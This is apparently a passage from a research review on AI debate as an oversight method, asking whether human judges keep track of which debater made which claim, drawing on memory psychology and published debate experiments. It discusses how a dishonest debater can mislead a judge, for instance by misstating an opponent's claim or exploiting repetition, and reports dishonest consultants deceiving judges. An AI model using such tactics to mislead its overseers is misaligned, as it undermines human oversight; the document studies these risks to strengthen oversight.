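Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005), in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, tested whether calling a claim false can lead people to remember it as true. They showed health claims such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel" to 32 people aged 18 to 25 and 32 aged 71 to 86. The word "true" or "false" followed each claim. Some claims appeared once and others three times, with the same label each time. Half an hour or three days later, people said whether each claim was true, false or new. The table shows how often they remembered a false claim as true.

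| Group and delay | Claim and label shown once | Claim and label shown three times |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults, 30 minutes | 28% | 17% |
| Older adults, three days | 28% | 40% |
| Younger adults, three days | 24% | 14% |

Repeating the warning helped everyone except the older adults who waited three days. Skurnik and colleagues think these people still found the repeated claims familiar but had forgotten the labels. Each person saw nine false claims once and nine three times, so a rise from 28% to 40% is only about one extra mistake per person. Only about half of the 32 older adults took the delayed test.

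Their second experiment is closer to a debate. Some people saw a claim twice, followed only by question marks, then saw it a third time and learned whether it was true. Twenty minutes later, the older adults in this group misremembered as true 35% of the false claims they had seen three times, compared with 24% of those they had seen once. The younger adults had no significant bias towards "true". If a debater lets a false claim stand for two rounds before denying it, an older judge may therefore have trouble remembering the denial even on the same day.

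A week's delay can have a similar effect on young adults. Maciuszek and Polczyk (2017), in *There was not, they did not*, played students a 68-second description of a house. It mentioned six objects as present and six as absent, as in "there is no porch". The students had to say which of 18 objects, these 12 and six that the recording hadn't mentioned, were in the house. In an immediate test, they wrongly placed 28% of the absent objects and 30% of the unmentioned ones in the house. Among those tested a week later, the figures were 50% and 31%.

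Maciuszek and Polczyk acknowledge that the extra errors may have come from mentioning an object rather than from denying it. The distinction matters less for debate, because a denial nearly always mentions what it denies. Avoiding the word "not" may not help a debater either. According to a 2019 follow-up, *There is no item vs. I wish there were an item*, implied denials cause false recall just as explicit ones do.

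Denial can also make people forget something true. In *If You Negate, You May Forget*, Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal (2014) showed students a film of an apartment and then asked about details, such as whether the bedroom carpet was yellow, to which those who had seen a blue carpet correctly answered "no". Twenty minutes later, the students had forgotten 12.3% of the objects they had correctly answered "no" about, compared with 5.5% of those they had correctly answered "yes" about. *The negation-induced forgetting effect remains even after reducing associative interference* reports the same pattern in a later experiment with a written story.

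In a debate, B might correct A by saying that the company tried the patch on five file names, not fifty. A judge who rejects the number fifty may be a little more likely to forget that there was a test. But the judge would be even more likely to forget it if B said nothing. In a second experiment by Mayo and colleagues, students forgot 16.8% of the objects they hadn't been asked about, compared with 5.3% after answering "no" and 2.5% after answering "yes".

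Results like those of Skurnik and colleagues led some psychologists, including Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2016), to warn that repeating a false claim in order to correct it could make people more likely to believe it later. Schwarz and colleagues recommended making the true information easy to process instead. Later experiments gave less cause for concern. In 2017, Briony Swire, Ullrich Ecker and Stephan Lewandowsky found that people over 65 had more trouble than younger people holding on to a correction, but did not believe the myths more than they had before the corrections. The same year, Ecker, Joshua Hogan and Lewandowsky found that corrections worked better when they explicitly repeated the false information.

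Debaters therefore have little reason to avoid restating a claim they want to refute. Judges risk forgetting a denial mainly when they are old, when days pass before the verdict, or when the claim has gone unanswered for some time. People in all these experiments also had to rely on memory, while a debate judge can usually reread the denial.

### One voice that sounds like several

Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, tested whether an opinion seems widely shared when one person repeats it. They told 177 students that five homeowners in New Jersey had discussed whether the state should preserve open space. Some students read one favourable comment, some read three by the same man, and some read the same three comments under three different names. All then estimated what percentage of the state's homeowners supported the idea.

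The average estimates were 56.9% after one comment, 66.0% after three by the same man and 72.2% after three by different people. The share of the possible increase that the lone speaker achieved was

$$\frac{66.0 - 56.9}{72.2 - 56.9} \approx 0.59.$$

Weaver and colleagues report that, across their studies, one person saying something three times was 90% as influential as three people each saying it once. Other writers often repeat this figure, which is more striking but seems to compare the estimates themselves rather than the increases. By that measure, a single comment in the New Jersey experiment would be 79% as influential as three people. The share of the increase is a better guide to what repetition adds, though it varied between experiments. In a smaller experiment about choosing a chief executive for the music company Napster, one employee who made three comments had at least as much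 influence as three employees.

The results were the same among the 137 of these 177 students who correctly reported how many people's comments they had read, so the students hadn't simply lost track of the speakers. In another experiment, students who saw an email three times on the page, apparently because of a software quirk, estimated support at 44.2% on average, compared with 38.3% among students who saw it once. The difference remained among those who knew the copies were identical.

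The effect of repetition depended on what people already knew about the group. When a member of an invented Belgian party called three times for a more moderate position on abortion, students estimated that 62.8% of the party agreed, compared with 42.7% after a single comment. When the speaker was a Republican, repetition made no significant difference, presumably because the students already knew where most Republicans stood. But prior knowledge may protect people only briefly. Students at Princeton knew that professional schools were unpopular on campus and initially ignored one student's repeated calls for them. After spending five minutes on an unrelated article, students who had read the repeated calls estimated more support than those who had read only one.

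Later work is consistent with this. *Illusory Consensus Effect* (Sutton, 2025) summarises a 2024 study by Jalbert and Pillai in which repeating information raised estimates of how many people believed or already knew it.

An AI debate has only two sides, so the judge has no crowd's opinion to misjudge, but they could still count the same evidence more than once. If A mentions the same successful test in three speeches, the judge may think several tests support the patch. The experiments on popularity don't show that this happens, but the familiarity that misled the students could mislead a judge too. If Liu and colleagues' debaters who kept returning to their opening facts gained anything by it, this effect may be why.

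A judge under a heavy load may also make a true attribution error. Weaver and colleagues describe an experiment by Rothbart and colleagues in which people read either 16 or 64 pairs of names and traits, such as "John is creative", with some pairs repeated. People who read 64 pairs were more likely to mistake repeated information about one person for information about several members of the group. In a debate between two speakers, the corresponding mistake is to think both sides made a claim that only one side kept repeating.

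### Familiar claims seem truer

People tend to believe a statement more when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people read a list of obscure statements and later rate the truth of some of those statements mixed with new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature. After correcting for this, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.44.

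If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means people would rate a repeated statement higher than a comparable new one about 60% of the time, instead of 50%. That is enough to matter when a judge has no other way to choose between two claims, but a judge with good evidence should be able to overcome it. The effect varied widely between studies, so 0.37 is not a reliable prediction for any particular setting.

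Repetition seems to increase belief in a claim whether one person or several people repeat it. *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* (Pillai and Fazio, 2024) reports three experiments in which 718 people read news headlines several times before rating their truth. In one experiment, either a single social media user or several different users shared each repeated headline, and repetition raised belief by a similar amount in both cases. It also made no difference whether people saw the same wording each time or versions from different news outlets. B's paraphrase of A's claim could therefore make the claim more familiar even if B never quotes A.

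Knowing which side made a claim doesn't stop repetition from making it seem truer. An article from USC Dornsife describes experiments with 172 people, most of whom accepted mainstream climate science. Climate-sceptic claims seemed truer to them after a single repetition, even when they could later identify the claims as sceptical. A debate judge could likewise remember that A made a claim, distrust A, and still find the claim more plausible because B repeated it while attacking it.

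A judge has some protection that the participants in many of these experiments lacked, because a judge asks from the start whether a claim is true. Pillai and Fazio, by contrast, first asked people how interesting each headline was. Ye and colleagues list rating accuracy at first sight among the measures that have reduced or eliminated the effect, and recommend encouraging people to evaluate truth early. They also describe research in which labelling false information as disputed by a fact-checker did little to reduce the effect, while labelling it plainly as false eliminated it. A debate judge who knows only that B disputes a claim may therefore be less protected than one who has seen B disprove it.

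How B phrases the rebuttal may matter too. Ye and colleagues discuss a theory that repetition increases belief only if the repeated statements have the same meaning. "A says the program checks every name, which is false" contains A's whole claim. "Names inside archives never reach the check" uses some of the same ideas but connects them differently, so it may do less to make A's claim familiar. But the judge may not realise which claim B is answering.

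### Forgetting why a source was untrustworthy

The sleeper effect occurs when a message that people initially discounted, for example because they distrusted its source, becomes more influential over time. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss described the classic case in 1951. People who read an article were at first more persuaded if it came from a trustworthy source, but four weeks later this advantage had disappeared. One explanation is that people still remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the source.

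In 1974, Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald reported that they had failed to find the effect in seven experiments, and asked whether it was time to abandon the idea. In 1988, Anthony Pratkanis, Greenwald and two colleagues reported that they could produce it reliably, but only under particular conditions. For example, people had to read the message before learning that it was unreliable.

In a 2004 meta-analysis, Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that persuasion grew over time when both the arguments and the reason for distrust had made a strong impression at first. The increase was greater when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for distrust came after the message.

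Debates meet several of these conditions. A makes a persuasive case and B then exposes A as a liar, so the reason for distrust comes second. The judge is also reading carefully. Most debates lack the delay, because a judge who reads a short transcript and rules at once has little time to forget the exposure. The danger is greater in debates that run over several sessions, as one of Michael and colleagues' debates did when the judge corrected a mistake a week later. By a later session, the judge may still be impressed by A's argument but have forgotten why they distrusted it.

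The effect could also help. In the "Jupiter's Joke" debate, a careless mistake about emeralds turned the judge against the side with the right answer. If the judge had forgotten the mistake and remembered the rest of the argument, the verdict might have been better.

### Why disagreement can make sources easier to remember

Repetition and rebuttal can confuse people about who said what, but conflict can also draw attention to the speakers. In 2012, Jason Braasch and colleagues gave people short news reports in which two sources either agreed or contradicted each other. Readers paid more attention to the sources and remembered them better when the sources disagreed. In 2016, Jean-François Rouet and colleagues found that contradictions in short narratives also drew readers' attention to sources.

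The researchers attribute this to readers trying to combine what they read into a single account of events. If one witness says a shop was open and another says it was closed, both statements can't fit into the same account, but the reader can make sense of them by remembering who said what. If the witnesses agree, the reader can simply remember that the shop was open.

This should help a judge remember who took which side on a disputed point. It probably outweighs the risk of forgotten denials when the debate is short, the judge rules soon afterwards and each rebuttal clearly contradicts a particular claim. Forgetting is more likely after a delay of several days, or when the judge has too much to keep track of to notice the contradiction. The news reports also contained only two sources and very few claims, so they can't show whether people would still pay attention to sources over dozens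 of disagreements.

Judges get the least help remembering who said what when a debater concedes a point. When A admits that names inside archives don't pass through the check, B has no reason to object, so the judge can add the gap to a single account of the program without remembering who mentioned it. A contradicts the admission only in turn 5, by claiming that the program checks every name, and by then the judge may have forgotten who made it.

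### Reporting the other side's words

A debater can quote an opponent's claim (direct speech) or report it with a phrase like "my opponent said that" (indirect speech). *The Influence of Direct and Indirect Speech on Source Memory* (Eerland and Zwaan, 2018) compared the two in four online experiments. People read a story about four colleagues, two men and two women, talking in a pub. One version put all 48 of their remarks in direct speech, and another put them in indirect speech. Readers then answered 24 questions about who had said what.

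| Experiment | Readers | Right person, indirect | Right person, direct | Right gender, indirect | Right gender, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 272 | 61% | 54% | 83% | 77% |
| 2 | 228 | 58% | 52% | 79% | 74% |
| 3 | 218 | 62% | 52% | 83% | 76% |
| 4 | 140 | 53% | 46% | not reported | not reported |

People were better at naming the right speaker with indirect speech in every experiment. The difference was not statistically significant in either of the first two experiments alone, but it was when the researchers combined the data. The third and fourth experiments began by describing each character's age, home state and appearance, and the difference was clear. The fourth also tested whether people remembered the remarks themselves. They scored 85% with both kinds of speech, so indirect speech seems to help specifically with remembering the speaker.

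Eerland and Zwaan suggest that a quotation moves the reader from the narrator's point of view to the character's. In "Jake said, 'I forgot my umbrella'", "I" and the tense belong to Jake's situation. This shift may weaken the link between the speaker's name and the words. "Jake said that he had forgotten his umbrella" keeps both within the narrator's sentence. However, earlier research found that people remember exact wording better when it is in direct speech.

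Debaters might therefore help a judge by writing "A admitted that names inside archives don't pass through the check" before quoting the few words that matter. The paraphrase connects the admission to A, and the quotation shows the judge A's wording. But nobody in these experiments judged a dispute. Eerland and Zwaan used a casual conversation, and they name political debates among the settings that still need testing.

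B also differs from a story's narrator in being a rival source. A judge who reads B's report of A's admission has seen the admission in speeches by both sides, and may remember only that it came up while B was speaking. Since the admission already sounds like something B would say, repeating A's name each time seems more important than choosing between direct and indirect speech.

### Misstating the opponent's position

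A judge can attribute a claim to the right side and still be wrong about what that side said. In turn 2 of the patch debate, A says that the check rejects every overlong name sent through the upload page. Suppose B answers, "A claims that the check rejects every overlong name, yet admits that names inside archives escape it." B has left out the words about the upload page, which makes A seem to contradict itself. A judge who correctly remembers that both parts came from A will still miss the problem without knowing A's original claim.

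Later wording can change what people remember. Mayo and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment by Loftus, Miller and Burns in which people saw a car at a stop sign and then answered a question that mentioned a yield sign. More than half later remembered a yield sign. B's false summary of A's claim could replace the claim in the judge's memory in the same way, especially if the summary is shorter and B repeats it. Unlike the people in the experiment, a judge with a transcript can check the original, but will do so only if something about the summary seems wrong.

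A misstatement that drops a condition is particularly hard to notice. People usually remember the gist of a claim better than its wording, and "every overlong name sent through the upload page" has nearly the same gist as "every overlong name". An outright invention would be more likely to surprise the judge. Verified quotes don't fully solve this problem, because B can quote A's words exactly but stop before the condition.

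A is best placed to notice when B misstates A's position, because A made the original claim and can point the judge back to it. But A can only do so if it has a turn left. B speaks last in the patch debate, so if B misstates A's position in turn 6, the judge will have to catch the error without A's help.

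## What experiments with human judges of AI debates found

In the most successful experiments so far, human judges picked the right side 84% to 88% of the time. This suggests that they didn't often lose track of who had claimed what, or that their verdicts didn't often depend on it. But those debates ran to about 1,000 words, and the judges could look back at the text.

### One or two turns of argument

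The first experiments with human judges found no benefit from debate. For one of them, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions from QuALITY, the test about long stories. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short passages from the story. The researchers gave 194 judges 90 seconds to look at the story, the passages and the two arguments. The text then disappeared, and the judges had 30 more seconds to answer.

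Judges who saw only the story were right 62.5% to 70.2% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding the passages raised this to 72.3% to 74.0%. Adding the arguments as well gave 67.7% to 71.7%, so the arguments didn't help. Forgetting is unlikely to explain this, because most judges answered before the text disappeared. Of the 91 who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading.

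The two arguments in this experiment didn't respond to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a counter-argument to each and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. Their 16 judges were the better half of a group of 32. They were right 72.8% of the time after the first arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments, compared with 74.8% when they saw only the story and the passages. They abstained about 7% of the time. The arguments again made no significant difference after the researchers changed the bonuses to reward abstaining when unsure.

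In a survey after a pilot, the judges mostly said they chose the argument that made the most sense and watched for logical inconsistencies. To spot an inconsistency within one side's case, a judge has to know which side made each claim. The researchers didn't check whether judges could do this. They had each writer attack option A in the first half of the questions and option B in the second half, partly so that writers wouldn't have to remember which answer they were arguing against. If professional writers might lose track with two arguments to look at, judges with four might too.

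Michael and colleagues later suggested other reasons for the poor results. The judges could skim the story themselves, so they needed the arguments less, and they couldn't ask questions. Because the exchange always ended after one reply, a writer could also make a misleading claim without having to defend it. But more turns don't always help. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), AI judges were equally accurate with one-turn and two-turn debates.

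### Hidden stories and verified quotes

Michael and colleagues also took their questions from QuALITY, but hid the story from the judge. The debaters could read it and reveal short verified quotes. Of the 19 people who served as debaters and judges, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Dishonest consultants deceived them in 40% of sessions. Some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful official answers, so the researchers estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy.

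Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of the debates and 80% of the consultancies. GPT-4 was a weak debater. On a scale from 1 to 5, judges gave it an average of 1.6 for engaging with the opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. Just over a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. A judge of such a debate has to follow two sides but gets little useful criticism from either.

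Khan and colleagues improved GPT-4 Turbo's debates by having it write 16 versions of each argument and pick the most persuasive. The 21 judges, chosen from 30 after a test phase, gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions from the same test. They were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

In both studies, people did about 10 points better with debate than with consultancy, except when GPT-4 debated without this selection. So in exchanges of about 1,000 words, the opponent's criticism helped judges more than having to keep two sides apart hurt them. Khan and colleagues' judges didn't seem to find it hard to keep the sides apart. Of the 16 who answered a survey during the study, 75% said debates were easier to judge than consultancies, and another 19% saw no difference.

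Judges who could question the debaters after each round did no better than those who read a finished transcript. If many judges had been unsure who had said what, asking should have helped. They may have known who had said what, or they may have been mistaken without realising it.

### Why judges chose the wrong side

Both teams reread the debates in which a judge had chosen the wrong answer and labelled the likely causes, allowing more than one per debate. The published percentages are consistent with 24 wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates between people and about 57 in Khan and colleagues' AI debates.

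| Cause of a wrong verdict | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The honest side used its evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| The judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| The judge relied on a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | does not apply |
| The honest side didn't answer its opponent | 21% | 26% |
| The debate was hard to follow even for an attentive judge | 4% | 9% |

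The labels for missed arguments and for confusing debates don't measure how often judges lost track of which debater said what. The first covers nine debates in the earlier study and about 14 in the later one. It applies whether the judge skipped an argument, failed to understand it or credited it to the other side. In the earlier study, it also covers only arguments by the honest debater, so it wouldn't fit a judge who mistook the dishonest debater's admission for an accusation by the honest one.

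The label for confusing debates covers one debate in the earlier study and about five in the later one. It describes the debate, so it doesn't show whether the judge mixed up the speakers. A debate can be hard to follow because the story's plot is tangled, even if it is always clear who is speaking. A judge can also mix up the speakers in a clear debate, especially after reading a concession that sounds like something the other side would say.

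Khan and colleagues also used a label for something close to confusing the two sides. In about two debates, the judge's written explanation supported one answer but the judge selected the other. These judges may have forgotten which debater argued for which answer, or may just have clicked the wrong button.

Some attribution errors could also have been recorded under other labels. If the honest debater left out a decisive quote and the judge credited a concession to the wrong side, a researcher reading the transcript would notice the missing quote first, because the transcript doesn't show what the judge remembered. And the researchers labelled only wrong verdicts, so they didn't count judges who confused the speakers but still chose the right answer.

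Judges reached the wrong verdict in 16% of the debates in the earlier study and 12% in the later one, so attribution errors can't have caused wrong verdicts in a larger share of debates than that. The true share is probably much smaller, because most of the wrong verdicts have another plausible explanation.

### Judges who start with an opinion

The QuALITY stories are fiction, so the judges had no prior opinion about the answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people did have opinions, COVID-19. They asked 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about it. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and after each round the judge could question either copy. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes.

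In 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the exchange to 70.1% after it, while in 448 consultancies it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate had a clear advantage among judges with mainstream views, who finished at 71.1% with debate and about 56% with consultancy. Sceptics finished at 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Much of the benefit came from judges keeping answers that were already right. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. This suggests that they could use one side's arguments to resist the other's. To do that, a judge needs to understand that the two sides disagree and which one supports their existing answer, but doesn't need to remember who made each claim.

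Carro and colleagues studied prior beliefs about less familiar topics in experiments with a total of 507 participants. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and molecules that are mirror images of those found in nature. In each group, about half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

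One debate was about American policy in the 1970s. The first debater said that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market, citing Concorde. The second said that the government had only paid for research and then given up, arguing that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The judge had no source to consult and no verified quotes.

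Among 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate about it, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 people) to 57.6% (53 people), a statistically significant gain. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among 80 people in consultancies, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

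The improvement is more convincing than the final accuracy. With 92 judges, the 95% interval around 57.6% runs from roughly 47% to 67%, so these judges may have done no better than guessing. The debate group also started 10 points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The 9-point gap between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance.

Poor tracking probably doesn't explain the low scores. Carro and colleagues told the debaters to keep to one line of argument so that they wouldn't drift towards a shared position. Only the first debater would mention Concorde's passengers, for example, so a judge who had forgotten who made that point could work it out from the content. Deciding whom to believe was much harder. Khan and colleagues had warned that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater can invent a different version of events.

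Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. They reached 58.4%, almost the same as the first group, but the rise from 50.6% was not statistically significant. If this result holds up, judges may take a general impression from a debate, for example that supersonic airliners existed, and apply it to the next question. They can do this even after forgetting every claim and who made it.

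### Several judges instead of one

Combining verdicts helped in two of the studies. If three judges make independent errors and each is right with probability $p$, a majority vote is right with probability

$$p^2(3-2p).$$

For $p = 0.88$, this gives 96%. Khan and colleagues pooled up to six verdicts on the same question, gave confident judges more weight, and reached 95% to 98% accuracy.

Carro and colleagues put 216 of their participants into groups of three, with all three members of each group having read the same debate. Individually, their judges were right about 59% of the time. If three judges with that accuracy made errors independently, their majority vote would be right about 63% of the time. The 72 groups' majority votes after the debate were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 43.1% when the researchers combined the same people's opinions from before the debate. Weighting the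 post-debate votes by confidence raised their accuracy to 65.3%.

In both studies, voting helped about as much as it would if judges' errors were independent. Voting helps much less when judges share a mistake, as with the concessions in the bridge debate, so shared mistakes of that kind probably didn't cause many of the wrong verdicts in these short debates. The comparison is rough because some questions were harder than others, and the judges of one question could share a misunderstanding that had nothing to do with who said what.

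Discussion did not significantly improve accuracy over voting alone. In another of Carro and colleagues' experiments, small groups of people read a debate, gave their answers, and then talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, although the gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2%, while average confidence had risen from 66 to 71. Other participants discussed the debate with two AI models, each arguing for one of the answers. Their accuracy went from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion, and neither change was significant.

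The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other commercial models barely changed or improved slightly. Carro and colleagues point out that the stronger models probably knew most of the facts from training, so they had little to gain from a debate.

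Panels of AI judges didn't reliably do better. When the researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 opposing beliefs and made groups of three agree on a verdict, accuracy dropped from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed models and personas.

Rahman and colleagues gave some AI judges the background and beliefs of particular people. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without personas.

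We can learn little about human memory from these results, because an AI judge receives the whole transcript as input when it decides. Unlike a person, it doesn't forget an early speech while reading a later one, though it can still confuse the two sides. A developer who replaced human judges with AI judges would have to test separately how well the AI judges track which side claimed what.

### How long the debates were

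The table compares the experiments with human judges. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with the same task without arguments, and the others used consultancy as the baseline.

| Study | Length of debate | How judges saw the text | Right with debate | Right in comparison | What else the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | One argument per side, up to 500 characters each, plus quotes | Disappeared after 90 seconds | 68–72% | 72–74% | Survey of strategies |
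| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | One argument and one counter-argument per side, plus quotes | Up to five minutes per judgment | 72.2% | 74.8% | Confidence, survey of strategies |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 2.7 rounds on average, about 1,000 words per session | Whole transcript on screen | 84% | 74% | Probabilities, comments each round, causes of errors |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | 3.8 rounds on average, about 1,000 words per session | Whole transcript on screen | 78% | 80% | Probabilities, comments each round |
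| Khan and colleagues | Three rounds, up to 900 words | Whole transcript on screen | 88% | 78% | Confidence, written reasons, causes of errors |
| Rahman and colleagues | Three rounds, sessions of about 11 minutes | Live exchange with judge's questions | 70.1% | 60.0% | Confidence, written reasons |
| Carro and colleagues | Three turns per side, up to 100 words each | In rounds, with an attention question before the verdict | 57.6% | 48.8% | Confidence, answer to the attention question |

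None of the measures in the last column tests whether a judge knows which side made a particular claim. The closest is the attention question that Carro and colleagues used to remove people who hadn't read properly. It was about a point both debaters agreed on, so that it wouldn't favour either answer, but this meant a judge could answer it without knowing who had said what. Asking which debater had mentioned a certain fact would have measured attribution directly, with almost no extra work.

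Accuracy shows no consistent trend with debate length across the studies, because they also differ in their questions, evidence and judges. Carro and colleagues' debates were shorter than Khan and colleagues', yet their judges did far worse. Khan and colleagues' judges had verified quotes and had passed a selection test, while Carro and colleagues' were ordinary online participants with no way to verify any facts. Liu and colleagues' judges, also recruited online, were right only about half the time after 600 to 800 words.

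Khan and colleagues varied argument length in an early experiment with 32 questions and 578 verdicts, including consultancies. Arguments were either 80 to 110 words or 300 to 350 words long, and six of the longer ones would make a debate of about 2,000 words. Across all their experiments in which people judged finished debates between versions of GPT-4, accuracy stayed between 86% and 92%, so there was no sign that it collapsed when arguments were longer. In the survey, 56% of judges said longer arguments were easier to judge, and 38% said length made no difference. Nearly half would have liked more than three rounds.

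These judges may have wanted more explanation, which longer speeches provide. But a debate can also be long because it has more exchanges, and then the judge has to connect a claim to a reply or contradiction many speeches later. Khan and colleagues tested this only with AI judges, in debates of up to six rounds. GPT-4 Turbo stayed accurate throughout, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo became significantly less accurate after two rounds.

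Short debates have problems too. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates came from judges who stopped after the first round, before either side could answer the other. Another 8% came from judges who changed their minds and ended the debate at once. Both groups would probably have done better if they had read more.

### Right verdicts without tracking

Judges can reach the right verdict in a short debate without knowing who said what. In Khan and colleagues' survey, 81% of judges said they relied mostly on quotes. A verified quote often settles a question about a story, whichever side presents it. In a related test, GPT-4 Turbo was a much more accurate judge when the debaters could only quote than when they could also argue, because the arguments gave the dishonest side more ways to mislead.

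The debates also contained few concessions, which are the statements whose attribution matters most and the ones judges are most likely to credit to the wrong side. Khan and colleagues noticed that AI models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, so they revised the instructions and chose questions to make this rarer. Carro and colleagues' rule about a consistent line of argument would have had a similar effect. Both teams had good reasons, because a debater that gives up doesn't test the judge.

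A simple model shows why accuracy can't reveal how well judges keep track. Let $a$ be the accuracy of a judge who never confuses the sides. Let $f$ be the fraction of debates in which the verdict depends on who said what, and $m$ the probability that the judge gets this wrong in such a debate. If every such mistake turns a right verdict into a wrong one, the accuracy that researchers observe is

$$a(1-fm).$$

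Suppose $a$ is 93%, close to the ceiling that Michael and colleagues estimated, and the observed accuracy is 88%. Then $fm$ is about 0.054. This could mean that every verdict depends on attribution and the judge fails 5.4% of the time, or that only 5.4% of verdicts depend on it and the judge fails every time. Accuracy is 88% in both cases, even though the first judge keeps excellent track of the speakers and the second doesn't keep track of them at all.

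Both $f$ and $m$ could be larger in a long technical debate, because the judge would have more claims to confuse, more time to forget them and fewer facts that a single quote could settle. If $f$ and $m$ are both 0.1 in short debates, the judge is right 92% of the time. If $f$ rises to 0.5 and $m$ to 0.4 in long ones, accuracy falls to 74%. Debate would then lose its advantage over consultancy, assuming that judges of equally long consultancies still reached the 74% to 78% accuracy that Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues found.

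## Transcripts, notes and claim tables as aids to the judge

In most experiments with human judges, the transcript stayed on screen with a name above every speech. Designers of longer debates could add other aids, such as marks on the evidence, notes in a fixed layout or a running table of each side's claims. Researchers have tested a few of these, mostly on jurors, witnesses and students, but others are only proposals.

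### What a labelled transcript leaves undone

A judge with a labelled transcript can look up who made any remark. In the software-patch debate, for example, a judge who wonders which side brought up zip archives can find the remark in turn 2, under A's name. But the judge has to realise that there is something to check and then find the passage.

A judge can easily find a claim in the transcript of a 900-word debate. Skimming half the text at 1,000 words a minute takes less than 30 seconds, but skimming half of a 30,000-word debate takes 15 minutes. A search box helps only if the judge remembers a word the debater used, since typing "zip" won't find a remark about "compressed uploads".

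People avoid much smaller efforts than this. In experiments that Wayne Gray and Wai-Tat Fu described in 2004, people programming a simulated video recorder tended to rely on their imperfect memory of the programme details when checking them meant uncovering them with the mouse. Christopher Sanchez and Jennifer Wiley found in 2009 that people also understood complex web texts less well when they had to scroll through them, especially people with a small working-memory capacity. Showing a debate one turn per page might therefore help judges follow it, but A's two contradictory statements would then never be on screen together.

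Neither experiment involved a debate. Researchers who tested AI debates with human judges recorded verdicts, confidence and reasons, but apparently not how often judges went back to an earlier turn, which software could easily log.

Easier searching can correct only some of a judge's errors. Let $u$ be the share of wrong attributions that the judge has doubts about, and $h$ the share of those doubts that the judge looks up. The transcript then corrects a fraction

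$$k = uh$$

of the errors. Suppose a judge attributes 70% of concessions correctly from memory, has doubts about half of the wrong ones and looks up 60% of those. Then $k$ is 0.3, and accuracy on concessions rises to 79%. A perfect search tool that led the judge to look up every doubt would raise it to 85%. In the remaining 15% of cases, the judge is sure of the wrong speaker. To correct those errors, an aid has to show the speaker's name to a judge who isn't looking for it.

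### Two displays of quoted evidence

Michael and colleagues listed both sides' quotes in a panel beside the transcript, in the order they appeared in the story, to help judges of longer debates see how the quotes fitted together. Each quote also had numbers giving its position in the story.

The debate about the spy Pashkov shows why this order can matter. Side B quoted the scene in which he sells arms to the Cubans. Side A quoted later scenes, in which he plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car and the police arrest them. The judge ruled for A partly because "all of A's ev[idence] postdates B's". The panel would have made this easy to see, but A had also pointed it out, so the verdict doesn't show that the panel helped. Michael and colleagues didn't compare judges with and without the panel.

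Sorting quotes by their place in the story helps a judge work out what happened, but it mixes the two sides' evidence, so it does little to help the judge remember which side relied on which passage.

The position numbers also showed the judge in the Pashkov debate that B had left out text between two short quotes from the account of the arms sale. They didn't show what that text said, so the judge asked B for all of it. B didn't provide it. When the judge asked again, B said the passage was longer than the quote limit allowed and supplied only parts of it.

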